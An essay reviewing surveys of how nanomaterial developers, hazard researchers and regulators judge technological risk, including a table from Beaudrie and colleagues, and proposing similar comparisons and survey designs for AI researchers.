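Johansson and Boholm (2017), in *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, describe a 2007 study by Powell that used interviews with 20 scientists to compare those who develop nanomaterials with those who study their hazards. The engineers, chemists and physicists who developed the materials generally saw little or no new risk, while the toxicologists and public health scientists thought there could well be new risks. Powell's explanation was that the first group saw its role in society as bringing progress and the second saw its role as protecting health.

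Johansson spent two years among such scientists in Sweden and California and found the same division. The developers spoke affectionately of their materials, while the toxicologists stressed how unpredictable the materials were. Yet both groups had the same standards for laboratory safety. The developers' optimism evidently didn't make them careless, which suggests it was partly a way of talking about their work.

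Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, tested the contrast with 404 experts in the United States and Canada. They asked whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks (all figures except the number of answers are percentages):

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Benefits greatly or somewhat outweigh risks | Don't know |
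|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 180 | 16 | 61 | 81 | 11 |
| Hazard researchers | 121 | 33 | 44 | 66 | 16 |
| Regulators | 103 | 32 | 28 | 58 | 23 |

Developers were the most hopeful, but part of the difference between the groups reflects how willing people were to give an opinion. Among those who gave one, 91% of developers, 79% of hazard researchers and 75% of regulators thought the benefits would be greater than the risks. The groups differed much more over whether the benefits would be *much* greater.

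Like AI safety researchers, hazard researchers have a stake in the danger being real, so we can't tell from the gap between them and the developers which group is biased. The groups' agreement is more informative, because most hazard researchers who had an opinion expected more benefit than risk even though their careers gave them a reason to emphasise the risk. This makes it unlikely that the majority view among developers came entirely from their own stake, a possibility we couldn't dismiss from the developers' answers alone.

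Beaudrie and colleagues also tried to explain the differences in perceived risk. They asked respondents to rate 14 uses of nanomaterials and ten other technologies and products, including nuclear power, vaccines and mobile phones. The best predictor of how risky someone found nanomaterials was how risky they found the other ten. A person's group explained only about 4% of the variation, and it had no clear effect after controlling for sex, education, experience, discipline and employer.

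This doesn't show that a person's role is unimportant. Among developers, 85% were purely physical scientists, compared with 14% of hazard researchers, so holding discipline constant removes most of what distinguishes the two groups. If nearly everyone who makes nanomaterials is a physical scientist, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of making them from the effect of being a physical scientist. Sex is easier to adjust for, because both groups included men and women (89% of developers and 60% of hazard researchers were men). Adjusting for sex, education and experience was enough to make the difference between the two groups statistically insignificant.

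### Comparisons to make in AI

In all three fields, the scientists who saw the least risk tended to be those closest to making or selling the technology. But the same people often saw less risk in things they had no connection with. Surveys of AI experts have looked for the first pattern but hardly at all for the second. Pew, AI Impacts and the University College London team all compared industry researchers with academics and mostly found small differences, but they asked only about AI. If they had also asked about nuclear power or genetically modified crops, we could tell whether hopeful researchers favor AI in particular, as self-interest would predict, or technology in general, as self-selection into the field would suggest.

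Nobody seems to have given AI researchers an equivalent of the toxicologists' two statements either. AI companies test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, much as chemical companies test products on animals. A pollster could tell a random half of researchers that a model had passed such a test and the other half that it had failed, then ask whether the test predicts how the model will behave in ordinary use. If company employees trusted passes more than failures, and the gap was smaller among academics, that would be evidence of motivated reasoning. This design would also avoid a weakness of the toxicology surveys, whose two statements differed in more than whether the result was welcome.

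Researchers who survey people about AI usually ask how much they have heard or thought about it, which measures interest as much as knowledge. They could easily add a short factual test, like the nuclear survey's radiation test. This would show whether the best-informed critics of AI are less worried than other critics, just as the best-informed Sierra Club members were less worried about nuclear waste than other members.

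Comparing AI experts by discipline and role may not require a new survey. If the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's views of AI's effects by type of expert, and Pew published its results by conference, the data would allow something close to the comparison of developers with hazard researchers.
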